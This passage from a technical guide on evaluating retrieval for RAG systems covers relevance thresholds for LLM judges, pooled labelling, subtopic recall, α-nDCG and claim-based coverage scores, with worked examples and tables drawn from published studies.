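The test set that Rahmani and colleagues used to compare LLM judges shows how much the threshold can change a score. Human assessors graded its 4,423 question-passage pairs, giving 2,005 a grade of 0, 1,233 a 1, 808 a 2 and 377 a 3. About 55% of the pairs count as relevant with a threshold of 1, 27% with a threshold of 2 and 9% with a threshold of 3. In the development set, which has 25 other questions from the same TREC track, the shares are 38%, 18% and 10%. Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 lowers the share by different amounts in the two sets, so no fixed correction can convert scores from one threshold to another.

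In the parental leave example, suppose a judge gives A's five passages the grades 3, 2, 2, 2, 2. B's grades are again 3, 1, 2, 0, 2, and its second passage is the announcement about the revised policy. For recall, suppose the passage on splitting the leave, which neither retriever found, has grade 2, and the collection holds twelve passages with grade 1, including the announcement.

| Threshold | Precision of A | Precision of B | Recall of A | Recall of B |
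|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

As the threshold rises, precision falls or stays the same. Recall can rise or fall, because a stricter threshold also reduces the number of passages the retriever should have found. At a threshold of 3, the collection has only one relevant passage, and both retrievers found it, so both get full recall. The scores no longer separate A from B, although B's context contains twice as many of the needed facts.

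Scores that depend on rank can also rise under a stricter threshold. B's Ragas context precision is 0.95 at a threshold of 1, 0.76 at 2 and 1.0 at 3. It reaches 1.0 because the only passage that counts as relevant at 3 is ranked first. Readers need to know both thresholds to compare two published scores of this kind.

### Where evaluators set the threshold

Early TREC assessors gave yes-or-no labels, and according to *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation* (2002), one sentence pertaining to the request was enough for a document to count as relevant. *Liberal relevance criteria of TREC* (Sormunen, 2002) reports a reassessment of documents for 38 TREC topics on a four-point scale. About half of the documents that TREC had counted as relevant were only marginally relevant. The low threshold suited TREC's intended task. TREC's instructions, quoted in *Graded Relevance Assessments and Graded Relevance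 Measures of NTCIR* (Sakai, 2019), told assessors to accept a document if they would use any of its information in writing a report.

NTCIR, a Japanese series of shared evaluations similar to TREC, collected relevance grades starting with its first round in 1998. For years its organisers converted the grades to yes-or-no labels in two ways and published both sets of results. In the later rounds with four grades, "rigid" relevance counted only the top two as relevant, while "relaxed" relevance also counted partially relevant documents. Sakai found that some organisers kept to yes-or-no scores even though they had grades, because the standard TREC scoring program accepted only yes-or-no labels or, for one team, because precision is easy to understand.

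In the NTCIR patent task, assessors looked for earlier patents that could invalidate a claim. They graded a patent A if it could do so alone and B if it could do so only together with others. Under the rigid threshold, a system got no credit for finding a complete pair of B patents. The relaxed threshold credited a system for finding just one of the pair, even though one is useless without the other. The same problem can arise in RAG when a question needs two passages together, and no threshold on single passages solves it.

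In an early Chinese-language task, three judges scored each document 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and the organisers averaged the scores. The relaxed threshold was an average of 1/3, so a document counted as relevant if one judge gave it 1 and the other two gave it 0. An evaluator who averages the grades of several LLM judges should check whether one high grade can have the same effect.

At TREC, the threshold has come to depend on whether assessors are grading documents or passages. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the TREC 2021 deep learning track*, describe a task for each, both graded from 0 to 3. Documents counted as relevant from grade 1 and passages from grade 2, because grade 1 is defined differently for each. A grade 1 document "provides some information relevant to the query, which may be minimal", while a grade 1 passage seems related to the query but does not answer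 it. *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track* (2025) gives the same rule for passages, and the test set of Rahmani and colleagues comes from that track.

Databricks' *Evaluate AI Search retrieval quality* also sets the threshold at 2 for precision and for the rank of the first relevant result. It labels a grade 1 document "Partially Relevant" but defines it as one that mentions the topic without giving useful information. Evaluators who borrow a threshold should therefore rely on the definitions of the grades rather than their labels.

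### Effect on the ranking of systems

If the choice of threshold shifted every system's score by a similar amount, it would do little harm to comparisons between systems. There is little evidence on whether this happens, and most of it is indirect.

*Cheap IR Evaluation* (Roitero, 2020) used 18 TREC topics to look for the threshold at which grades best reproduce yes-or-no labels. One set of grades came from Sormunen's expert reassessment. With a threshold of 1, these grades agreed with TREC's original labels at 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement fell to 0.14 with a threshold of 2 and −0.36 with a threshold of 3. The lowest threshold was best for 17 of the 18 topics, which fits the low bar for relevance that TREC's assessors used.

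For grades from paid online workers, however, the best threshold on average was 2. These workers were more generous than the experts. On one topic, they accepted 197 of 342 documents, while the experts accepted 34. The best threshold therefore depends on the graders as well as the scale. This matters for LLM judges, which also tend to be generous.

Roitero then ranked the competing search systems with the converted labels. A single threshold for the workers' four-point grades gave rankings that correlated with those from TREC's labels at a tau of 0.71 to 0.73, depending on the method used to choose it. A separate threshold for each topic gave a similar range, 0.69 to 0.74. The similarity is a good reason not to set a threshold for every question, though it does not show how a badly chosen single threshold would affect the rankings.

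For his thesis *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics*, Sirotkin (2012) had people rate web results on a six-point scale and say which of two result lists they preferred. He then tested how often a score calculated from the ratings picked the preferred list. Splitting the scale in the middle, into relevant and irrelevant, predicted preferences almost as well as using all six grades. Very strict and very lax splits did far worse. The study was small, and its users were people reading a list of links, not models answering from a context.

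Automatic judges differ in how sensitive they are to the threshold. The recent paper *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* used rerankers as judges, counting a passage as relevant if its score exceeded a threshold. When the judge was RankLLaMA, changing the threshold substantially changed the ranking of systems, especially when systems were scored by the rank of their first relevant result. The ranking changed much less when the judge was Rank1.

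In the Portuguese-language tests mentioned in the previous section, LLM labels ranked systems reliably by nDCG but not by precision. *NormasTCU* (2026), which covers a specialised domain, reports the same weakness for recall over the top ten, but not for the rank of the first relevant result. Relevant documents are often scarce in such domains, so a few documents wrongly labelled relevant can make up a large part of the total counted as relevant. The relevance threshold can't fully explain the weakness, since the rank of the first relevant result also depends on one.

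### The comparison in CRUX

*Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG* (Ju, Verberne and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test in a RAG setting. Its framework, CRUX, scores coverage by sub-questions. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model grades how well each passage answers each sub-question from 0 to 5, and a sub-question counts as covered if at least one passage reaches the threshold. The threshold here decides whether a fact is present, so it affects coverage and not precision.

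They compared thresholds of 3 and 5 on 21 retrieval pipelines and 50 report requests. For each threshold, they ranked the pipelines by the coverage of their retrieved contexts and again by the coverage of the reports that a model wrote from those contexts.

| Threshold | Mean coverage of contexts (%) | Mean coverage of reports (%) | Tau between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50.1 | 40.4 | 0.676 |
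| 5 | 42.6 | 35.6 | 0.562 |

(The paper prints the two coverage columns under each other's headings. Its main results show which is which.)

If ties are ignored, the two rankings disagree on about 34 of the 210 pairs of pipelines at a threshold of 3 (tau = 0.676) and about 46 at a threshold of 5 (tau = 0.562). Ju and colleagues made 3 their default because of this closer agreement. They also said that the scores differed slightly more between pipelines at 3, but this reason is weak because only the scores of the reports varied more at that threshold. The standard deviation for the contexts was 3.5 points at 3 and 3.6 at 5.

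The result supports a threshold of 3 over one of 5 in this set-up, but little more. The comparison covered only those two thresholds on one dataset, so it doesn't show how 2 or 4 would have done. Many of the 21 pipelines share a retriever or a reranker, so they are not independent cases. The threshold applied to the reports as well as the contexts, so changing it changed both the predictor and the target. The comparison therefore can't settle which threshold on the passages best predicts a fixed measure of answer quality, which is what an evaluator wants to know.

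A comparison with human grades suggests why a threshold of 5 did worse. Annotators graded 226 pairs of passage and sub-question on the same scale as the model. At a threshold of 3, the model's grades identified only about 40% of the pairs that people considered answerable, so that threshold was already too strict and 5 was stricter. A threshold of 2 might have done even better than 3. It is also hard to tell whether a passage graded 3 answers the sub-question, because the grade is defined as "partially relevant and complete, with noticeable gaps or inaccuracies".

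### A procedure for choosing

The threshold should depend mostly on how the grades are defined. In RAG, a passage is useful if it contributes something to the answer, so the threshold should be the lowest grade whose definition requires a contribution, which is 2 on the TREC passage scale. If the definitions don't separate passages that contribute from those that don't, as on the 0 to 5 scale in CRUX, the evaluator should rewrite the scale before choosing a threshold.

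Another argument against a threshold of 1 in RAG is that a model that answers in one step cannot follow the links on a related page that lacks the answer, or use the page to decide what to search for next, as a person may. A threshold of 1 could also reward the retriever for the distracting passages described in the previous section.

The next consideration is the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the share of passages with a given grade that are in fact useful, m the cost of leaving out a useful passage, and u the cost of counting a useless one. The grade should count as relevant if p × m is greater than (1 − p) × u, which is the same as:

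p > u ÷ (u + m)

Suppose people find 15% of grade 1 passages useful, 60% of grade 2 passages and 90% of grade 3 passages. If leaving out a useful passage is three times as bad as counting a useless one, a grade should count as relevant when more than 1/4 of its passages are useful, so the threshold is 2. If it is nine times as bad, the share only has to exceed 1/10, and the threshold drops to 1.

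The right threshold depends on which stage of the system the evaluator is measuring. A low threshold suits a first search whose results go to a reranker, because the reranker can move useless passages down but can't recover ones the search missed. In the final context, a useless passage goes straight to the model, so the threshold should be higher, particularly if a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

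The values of p have to come from human labels because LLM judges can be biased in either direction. They are often too generous, as *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) also notes, but the one in CRUX was too strict. People should label a random sample of passages from each grade, especially the two grades on either side of the likely threshold. A hundred passages per grade are enough to estimate p to within about ten percentage points. If only 20% of the passages that a generous judge grades 2 are useful, and m is three times u, the threshold for that judge moves up to 3.

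Asking the judge for grades and applying the threshold afterwards is better than asking for a yes or no. When Yu and colleagues used the TREC rule to convert their models' grades to yes or no, the models overrated fewer passages than when answering yes or no directly. Many of the grading errors were between levels on the same side of the threshold, so the conversion removed them.

Overall agreement with people is a poor guide to the best threshold when most passages are useless. In Jeong's data, a judge that rejected every article would have been right 87.7% of the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was right 88.2% of the time, but only about half of the articles it accepted were relevant. Measures that correct for chance can fail too. For two of Roitero's topics, one method chose a threshold so high that no document reached it, because labels agree perfectly when they are all 0. The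 evaluator should therefore count separately the useful passages a threshold excludes and the useless ones it admits.

If two thresholds still seem reasonable, the evaluator can calculate retrieval scores with each one for a range of retrievers or contexts and see which scores follow answer quality more closely. The measure of answer quality has to stay the same throughout, unlike in CRUX. The evaluator should choose the threshold on one set of questions and confirm the choice on another, because with a few dozen questions one threshold may do better by chance. If the second set does not confirm the difference, it is better to choose based on the wording of the grades.

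After that, the threshold should stay fixed. *Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on a search and recommendation system, treats the threshold as part of the measuring instrument, along with the model and its version, the prompt, the grading instructions, the scale and the decoding settings. Validation covers this combination as a whole, so good agreement at one threshold is not evidence of good agreement at another. An evaluator who switches to a newer judge model has to validate it again on the human-graded sample, even if the prompt and threshold are unchanged.

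Finally, the report should also give results at the neighbouring thresholds, as the NTCIR organisers did. This requires no further grading, and it shows whether a comparison depends on the threshold. Suppose a third retriever's passages have the grades 3, 3, 1, 0, 0. Its precision is 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4 at thresholds of 1, 2 and 3, against 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 for B. B is ahead at the first two thresholds and behind at the third. A reader who wants passages that answer the question outright would therefore choose the third retriever, while one who wants every passage with something to contribute would choose B.

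### Keeping the grades

An evaluator can avoid the threshold by using a score computed directly from the grades, such as nDCG or a plain average. This makes sense for comparing rerankers, which are meant to put the best passages first. Sakai points out that yes-or-no scores can't fully replace graded ones for this purpose. A list of partially relevant documents ties with a list of useless ones if partial relevance doesn't count, and with a list of fully relevant ones if it does. Reporting both scores separates all three lists, but neither score rewards a system for sorting its results from best to worst.

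When the order of passages in a context matters little, reporting precision at every threshold loses no information about the grades. The three precisions add up to the average grade, which is 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.2 = 2.2 for A and 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.6 for B. The separate values also distinguish between contexts with the same average. An average of 1.5 could come from a context in which half of the passages are perfect and half are useless, or from one with no passage graded above 2. Databricks reports the share of results at each level next to the average for this reason.

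Judges also disagree more when they assign grades. Arabzadeh and Clarke note that graded judgements are more subjective and need more detailed guidelines and more training for assessors. With a threshold of 2, a good passage counts as relevant whether a judge gives it a 2 or a 3, but a graded score would change. In Sirotkin's study, using all six grades had only a small advantage over splitting them in the middle, so a sensible threshold may lose little.

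Graded scores still require a decision about how much each grade is worth. The simplest choice is to use the grade itself, as in the nDCG calculation for B in the previous section. Databricks instead defines the value as 2 to the power of the grade, minus 1, so that grades 1, 2 and 3 are worth 1, 3 and 7, although one worked example on the same page uses the plain grades. An early TREC web task made a highly relevant document worth a hundred times as much as a relevant one. In one of NTCIR's web tasks, the organisers scored the same three-level grades with the values 3, 2, 0, then with 3, 0, 0 and with 3, 3, 0. The last two sets act as thresholds because they give each grade either full value or none.

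These values can change which of two contexts scores higher. For example, one context might have a single passage of grade 3 followed by four useless ones, and another might have two passages of grade 2 followed by three useless ones. The second has the higher DCG with the plain grades (3.26 against 3.0), but the first has the higher DCG with Databricks' values (7.0 against 4.89). The first context is better if its grade 3 passage answers the whole question. The second may be better if the question needs two facts and each grade 2 passage supplies one. The grades alone aren't enough to tell which case applies.

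## Scoring coverage from labelled passages and facts

The simplest way to score coverage is to have someone mark the passages that the retriever should find for each test question. Recall is the share of these passages, called reference contexts, that the retriever returns. Software can match retrieved passages to reference contexts by identifier or by text. In a Ragas example of matching by identifier, the retriever returns documents 1, 2 and 3 when the references are documents 1, 4, 5 and 6, so recall is 0.25. Matching by text compares the wording of the passages with an ordinary string measure. In an example of this method, the retriever finds one of two reference sentences, so recall is 0.5.

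Neither version needs a language model, so an evaluator can run both after every change to the system. New benchmarks still use this method. *WINSYN* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) uses generated collections of workplace emails with questions and answers. One of its scores is the share of the emails cited for the correct answer that appear anywhere in the retrieved set.

### Where reference contexts fail

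When two passages hold the same fact and only one is marked, recall can depend on which one the evaluator marked. In the parental leave example, A's first and fourth passages both give the length of the leave and the pay. Suppose the evaluator marks four passages as references: one of these two, and one each on who qualifies, notice and splitting the leave. If the evaluator marked A's first passage, which B also retrieved, B has three of the four references and its recall is 0.75. With A's fourth passage marked instead, B's recall is 0.5, although its context is the same. A's recall is 0.25 in both cases.

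Duplication of this kind is common in technical documentation. *FreshStack* (Thakur, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents five test collections built from programming questions on Stack Overflow and from code and documentation on GitHub. Each fact needed for an answer had 2.9 to 5.7 supporting documents on average, depending on the collection. An evaluator who marked one document per fact would leave most of the supporting documents unmarked.

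Splitting the documents again also breaks the match, because the new passages have different identifiers and boundaries. A small edit can have the same effect. *Chunk Recomputation under Real Document Revisions* (Bian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 120 pairs of successive revisions of Wikipedia articles. In one English article, the edit affected only 0.13% of the text, but splitting the article into fixed-size passages left 49% of the new version in passages that were not identical to any old one. Splitting at paragraph breaks reduced this to 8%.

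Matching by text similarity tolerates small shifts but requires a similarity threshold. Searching each passage for the answer's text is less reliable. *Lightweight Chunk Selection for Mobile Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that a passage can contain the answer's words without stating the relation the question asks about, and can also support the answer in different words.

Bian and colleagues had annotators mark the evidence by its character positions in the source document. Annotators could also list alternative sets of evidence, and the retriever succeeded on a question if its passages together covered at least one complete set. These labels don't depend on how the software splits the document, so they allow a fair comparison of splitting methods. However, editing a document invalidates its labels, so the annotators had to label the old and new versions separately.

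Labels also become outdated as the collection changes. In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the FreshStack collection for LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, from snapshots of ten code repositories in October 2024 and October 2025. LangChain's own repository shrank from 11,037 documents to 3,628, and its share of all relevant documents fell from 51% to 25%. The information was still available, mostly in other repositories, and 639 of the 640 facts needed for 203 questions still had at least one supporting document. Because each document's identifier consists of its repository, file path and position in the file, a retriever that found the new copies would get no credit under the old labels.

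Kuissi and colleagues therefore had a language model judge the new snapshot from scratch. The rankings of 14 retrieval models were almost identical across the two years when scored by recall over the top 50 documents (tau = 0.978), but less similar when scored by coverage over the top 20 (tau = 0.692). This may be partly because the coverage scores were close together. Six of the 14 models scored between 0.79 and 0.83 in 2024, so small changes were enough to reorder them.

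### Pooling and unjudged passages

Marking every relevant passage would solve the problem of duplicates, but nobody can read a whole collection for every question. Evaluators therefore use pooling, which Clarke, Culpepper and Moffat (2015) describe in *Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments*. Several systems retrieve documents for the same question, and judges assess only those that at least one system ranked within a chosen depth, such as the top 100.

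Pooled recall depends on which systems contribute to the pool. Suppose only retriever A contributes for the parental leave question. The judges know of five relevant passages, all retrieved by A. A's recall is 5/5 and B's is 1/5, because nobody has judged B's passages on eligibility and notice. When B also contributes, the judges assess its four new passages and find two more relevant ones, so recall becomes 5/7 for A and 3/7 for B. Both values are higher than the true ones, 5/8 and 3/8, because neither retriever found the passage on splitting the leave.

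In the example, relevant passages that no system found make every system's recall too high. A separate error makes a new system's recall too low when only that system found some of the relevant passages, and this can reverse a comparison.

Clarke, Culpepper and Moffat list three ways to treat unjudged documents, all with drawbacks. The evaluator can count them as irrelevant (the usual choice), remove them from the ranking, or report the range of possible scores. When only A has contributed to the pool, just one of B's five passages has been judged, and it is relevant. B's true precision is 0.6, but it scores 0.2 if the unjudged passages count as irrelevant and 1.0 if they are removed. The range of possible scores is 0.2 to 1.0.

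If most of the judged passages in a pool are relevant, the pool probably misses other relevant passages. *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025) gives the rule of thumb that the judgements for a question are complete enough for reuse if no more than 40% of them are positive. The rule is based on simulations that left out some of the systems. In the example, seven of the nine passages in the joint pool (78%) are relevant, so the pool is much too shallow.

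LLM judges make it affordable to assess the documents a new system adds, but they label too many documents relevant, which makes the labels harder to reuse. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) found that LLM judges marked fewer documents as relevant when given a fuller description of what the searcher needed, though still more than people did. Judges given only the query also agreed least with one another.

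### The incremental pooling study

Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, tested how well an LLM judge can maintain a growing pool. Each system retrieves its top 100 documents for each question. GPT-4.1 grades each distinct question-document pair once, from 0 (not relevant) to 2 (a complete answer), and all systems share the labels. When a new system is added, GPT-4.1 grades only the pairs that have no label yet.

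The researchers compared 11 systems on four test collections that already had human labels. Five of the systems used embedding models, five combined those models with keyword search, and one used keyword search alone. The table shows recall over the top 100 results.

| Collection | Questions | Tau with human labels | System pairs in the same order (%) | Mean change in recall with LLM labels (%) |
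|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiQA (finance) | 648 | 0.709 | 85 | −39 |
| TREC-COVID (medical research) | 50 | 0.673 | 84 | +161 |
| Natural Questions | 500 | 0.600 | 80 | −37 |
| FinRAGBench-V (financial documents) | 536 | 0.855 | 93 | −17 |

The order of the systems is fairly reliable, but their recall values are not. On three collections, GPT-4.1 found many relevant documents that people had not marked, so every system's recall fell. On TREC-COVID, experts had labelled so many documents per question that the pool held only some of them, so recall rose. Within each collection, recall shifted by a similar amount for all systems, so their order mostly stayed the same. A pooled recall of 0.7 is useful for comparing systems in the same pool, but it doesn't mean that a system finds 70% of the relevant documents in the collection.

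The human labels are also a weak standard on Natural Questions and FinRAGBench-V, which have only about one marked document per question and therefore have unmarked duplicates. Some of the disagreements on these two collections may be mistakes in the human ranking.

The order of 191 of the 220 system pairs by nDCG over the top ten was the same under both sets of labels. Nelson and colleagues resampled the questions to see which of the orderings from human labels were uncertain. They attribute 20 of 27 disagreements to this uncertainty, although their table implies there were 29. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade the whole TREC-COVID pool. Its grades differed from GPT-4.1's on 27% of the documents, but 89% of the system pairs had the same order by recall under both models' grades.

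To measure the bias against newcomers, they took each family of models in turn, removed the documents that only that family had found, and counted them as irrelevant. This reversed ten pairs on TREC-COVID, eight on FiQA, one on FinRAGBench-V and none on Natural Questions. The size of the bias thus depends on how much the systems' results overlap. Judging the missing documents necessarily corrected all 19 reversals, because it restored the full pool.

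Adding a system to the pool also changes the scores of the systems already in it. Their precision stays fixed, but their recall falls if the new system finds relevant documents that the others all missed. On a single question, recall falls by the same proportion for every earlier system, so their order can't change. Their order can still reverse when recall is averaged over many questions, because the proportion differs from question to question. Nelson and colleagues added the 11 systems in 500 random orders per collection and looked for such reversals in nDCG. Only pairs with final scores less than 0.001 apart switched places.

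They then used the method to choose a retriever for answering questions about financial news. Over four weeks, the pool grew from five configurations to 62, which they tested on 303 questions and reworded versions of them. Sharing the labels reduced the judgements needed from 3.77 million to 766,350, which cost about $800.

The tests did not include rerankers, and more judging does not help with a passage that every system misses. Sixty-two configurations of five embedding models may well miss the same passages. Thakur and colleagues reduced this risk in FreshStack by also searching with the correct answer and the list of facts, neither of which the systems under test receive. In the parental leave example, a search for "parents may split the leave" would probably add the missing passage to the pool.

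### From passages to facts

Even with complete labels, A gets a higher recall over passages because of its repetitions. Recording which facts each passage contains fixes this. *Beyond Independent Relevance* (Zhai, Cohen and Lafferty, 2003) used labels of this kind from a TREC task on searching for many aspects of a topic. For a request about the applications of robotics, assessors had read a pool of documents and listed 35 subtopics, including spot welding and inventory control. Each document's label therefore has 35 yes-or-no entries, one for each subtopic. The 20 topics had between 7 and 56 subtopics each.

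From these labels Zhai and colleagues defined subtopic recall. If S(d) is the set of subtopics that document d covers and n is the number of subtopics, then:

Subtopic recall@k = |S(d₁) ∪ S(d₂) ∪ … ∪ S(d_k)| ÷ n

With nuggets as the subtopics, this is the same as coverage@k, so A again scores 0.4 and B 0.8.

Gaps in the pool distort this score less than recall over passages, because the denominator is the list of facts, which does not depend on what the systems found. Once both A and B have contributed to the pool, their subtopic recall is correct, even though nobody has found the passage on splitting the leave. The score is still biased against systems that did not contribute to the pool. If only A had contributed, B would get credit for only F1 and F2, and the two retrievers would tie at 0.4. Zhai and colleagues likewise assumed that unjudged documents cover no subtopics, which they call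 a strong assumption.

They also defined subtopic precision, which is the number of documents the best possible ranking needs to reach a given subtopic recall, divided by the number the system needs. B reaches a recall of 0.8 with its fifth passage, and the best ranking could reach it with three, so B's subtopic precision at that level is 3/5. A never reaches 0.8. Scores are easier to compare across questions because the measure accounts for some questions needing more passages than others.

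Labelling facts takes more work because the judge has to check every passage against every fact. Thakur and colleagues had GPT-4o write the facts from accepted Stack Overflow answers, and reduced the number of calls by giving it up to 20 documents and all the facts for a question at once. Each decision is simpler, though, because it is usually clear whether a document supports a single short fact, whereas their questions run to several hundred words or code symbols and a document may address only part of one.

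A long passage can hold more facts than a short one, so subtopic recall over the top five passages favours systems with longer passages. When systems split their documents differently, it is fairer to allow each the same number of retrieved tokens, as Bian and colleagues did with a limit of 2,048.

### α-nDCG

Subtopic recall ignores the order of the passages. Clarke, Kolla and colleagues (2008), in *Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation*, proposed a version of nDCG that takes account of both order and repetition. The gain of the passage at rank k is:

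G[k] = Σ J(d_k, i) × (1 − α)^r_i

The sum runs over the facts. J(d_k, i) is 1 if passage d_k contains fact i and 0 otherwise, and r_i is the number of earlier passages that contain it. With α = 0, the gain is the number of facts in the passage. With α = 0.5, a fact is worth 1 the first time it appears, 0.5 the second, 0.25 the third, and so on. As in ordinary nDCG, the evaluator divides each gain by log₂(rank + 1) and adds up the results.

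| Rank | Divisor | A, no penalty | A, α = 0.5 | B, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.32 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.58 | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Discounted total | | 4.38 | 2.83 | 2.89 |

B repeats nothing, so the penalty leaves its total at 2.89. A falls from 4.38 to 2.83 and loses its lead.

The last step divides each total by the total for the best possible ranking. Finding that ranking exactly is computationally hard, so Clarke and colleagues approximate it by taking the passage with the highest remaining gain at each rank. Here the best five passages in the collection have gains of 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which total 3.95 after discounting by rank. The α-nDCG is 0.72 for A and 0.73 for B.

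This near tie contrasts with subtopic recall, which is 0.4 for A and 0.8 for B. One reason is that α-nDCG still gives credit for repetition, so A's last four passages add 0.83 to its total without adding a new fact. *An Axiomatic Analysis of Diversity Evaluation Metrics* (2018), which compares the formal properties of such measures, notes that subtopic recall counts only the first relevant document for each aspect. The other reason is the rank discount, which reduces the contribution of B's passage on the notice period, at rank 5, to 0.39. If B's three useful passages came first, its total would rise to 3.13, although the context would contain the same text.

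The order of A and B also depends on α, with A leading at any value below about 0.475. Many evaluators use 0.5 by convention, but the accuracy of the labels can guide the choice, because Clarke and colleagues interpret α as the probability that a passage labelled as containing a fact really contains it. A repetition earns credit because the earlier label may have been wrong. For part of their data they used text patterns to find the facts, and when they checked the patterns, only 36% of the matches were correct, so they suggested that α might be 0.36. At that value A leads by 3.18 to 2.89. If 90% of the labels are correct, α should be 0.9, and B leads by 2.89 to 2.12.

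In their own experiment, whether pseudo-relevance feedback improved the score depended on α. This technique adds words from the top results to the query and searches again, which tends to bring up more documents like the first ones. On 75 TREC question sets, it improved the score when α was 0. The improvement disappeared at 0.5, and at higher values the score was slightly, but not significantly, below that of plain search.

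Subtopic recall is the better main score for a model that reads the whole context, because rank and repetition make little difference to such a model. k should be the number of passages the model receives. α-nDCG is more useful for tuning a reranker or deciding how far to shorten the context, because it rises when new facts appear early. Clarke and colleagues concede that repetition may increase a reader's confidence in a fact, so an evaluator who wants a model to check its sources against each other has a reason to give repetition some credit.

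### CoverageBench

Few test collections have labels for facts, and most that do are small. CoverageBench, by Samuel and colleagues, adapts seven existing collections to a common format and has 334 topics in total.

| Collection | Topics | Mean nuggets per topic | What counts as a nugget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAsT 2020 | 25 | 6.1 | A follow-up question in a conversation |
| Fair Ranking 2022 | 50 | 29.7 | A world region or level of popularity |
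| NeuCLIR 2024 | 19 | 14.9 | A fact for a news report |
| RAG 2024 | 56 | 13.9 | A fact for an answer |
| RAGTIME 2025 | 34 | 15.6 | A question and answer for a news report |
| CRUX-MultiNews | 100 | 14.2 | A sub-question from a news summary |
| CRUX-DUC04 | 50 | 7.8 | A sub-question from a news summary |

Fair Ranking is further than the other six from what a RAG system has to do. Its topics require articles from many regions and on both famous and obscure subjects, so it measures variety more than the completeness of an answer.

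NeuCLIR and the two CRUX collections already had labels linking facts to documents, and the researchers derived Fair Ranking's labels from existing descriptions of the articles. For the other three collections, they used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. On RAGTIME, the model checked pooled documents against the nuggets 686,576 times and found a match in 38,108 cases (5.6%).

The checks on these labels are uneven. On RAG 2024, Samuel and colleagues treated a document as relevant if Llama found at least one nugget in it. Measured against TREC's relevance labels, Llama's recall was 90% and its precision 69%. On RAGTIME, Llama confirmed 72% of the links they could infer from the official assessments. They inspected 60 of the links it had rejected and found that only 17 were genuine, so its true recall may be nearer 90%. They report no such check on the links it accepted. Wrongly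 accepted links matter more for coverage than for most scores, because one false label is enough to count a fact as found.

RAGTIME's nuggets came from documents that the participating systems had retrieved. The nugget list could therefore omit a fact that every system missed, and the denominator of the coverage score would then depend on which documents those systems retrieved.

Samuel and colleagues tested six configurations. They ran a keyword search (BM25) and an embedding model (Qwen3-8B), each alone and with each of two rerankers. The table gives averages over the seven collections for the top 20 documents.

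| First search | Reranker | nDCG | α-nDCG | Subtopic recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | none | 0.431 | 0.385 | 0.565 |
| BM25 | Qwen3-Reranker | 0.518 | 0.461 | 0.617 |
| BM25 | Rank1 | 0.541 | 0.497 | 0.639 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-Reranker | 0.632 | 0.521 | 0.672 |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 0.650 | 0.522 | 0.683 |
| Qwen3-8B | Rank1 | 0.676 | 0.543 | 0.702 |

Average scores on all three measures ranked the six configurations in the same order. The best configuration covered only 70% of the nuggets with 20 documents. Qwen3-Reranker raised all the averages when used after the keyword search but lowered them when used after the embedding model.

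The measures differ more within single collections. The configuration with the highest nDCG also had the highest α-nDCG in all seven, but it had the highest subtopic recall in only five. In CRUX-MultiNews, the embedding model had its highest nDCG with Qwen3-Reranker but its highest subtopic recall with Rank1 (0.831 against 0.817). In CAsT, keyword search with Rank1 had the highest subtopic recall, 0.639 against 0.619 for the configuration with the highest nDCG, but its nDCG was much lower (0.584 against 0.704). These gaps in subtopic recall are small and CAsT has only 25 topics, so they are weak evidence about which configuration is better. The results do suggest that α-nDCG tends to follow relevance, and that an evaluator would learn more about missing facts by reporting subtopic recall beside nDCG than by reporting α-nDCG.

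## Scoring coverage from a reference answer

A correct and complete answer to a test question contains the facts that the retriever should find. The evaluator can split this reference answer into claims and check which of them the retrieved context supports. Nobody has to mark the relevant passages, and duplicates aren't a problem because any passage that contains a fact can support the claim. *CloneMem* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that imitate a particular person, uses this kind of score because the records of a person's life are repetitive, and matching them by identifier may underestimate the retriever's performance.

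### Ragas context recall

Ragas treats the reference answer as a stand-in for reference contexts, which take a long time to annotate. Its formula is:

Context recall = (claims in the reference answer that the retrieved context supports) ÷ (claims in the reference answer)

Ragas's code joins the retrieved passages into one text and sends it to an LLM judge with the question and the reference answer. For each sentence in the reference answer, the judge gives a reason and returns 1 if the passages support the sentence or 0 if they don't. The score is the average of these values.

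Suppose the reference answer about parental leave is: "Leave lasts 16 weeks. Employees receive 80% of their salary during it. They qualify after six months in the job. They must give eight weeks' notice. Parents may split the leave between them." These five claims match F1 to F5, so if the judge makes no mistakes, context recall equals coverage, which is 2/5 for A and 4/5 for B.

The denominator is the number of sentences the judge returns, not a number fixed in advance. If the judge skips the sentence about splitting the leave when it scores A, A gets 2/4 instead of 2/5. Confident AI, the company behind DeepEval, describes a two-step version in which a model first extracts the statements from the reference answer and then classifies each one. An evaluator who separates the steps can save the list of statements, correct it by hand and use it for every retriever.

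### RAGChecker's claim recall

*RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu et al., 2024) uses the same ratio and calls it claim recall. It uses Llama 3 70B to extract the claims and, in a separate step, to check them. Unlike Ragas, it checks each claim against each passage separately. The resulting labels also give precision, because a passage counts as relevant if it supports at least one claim.

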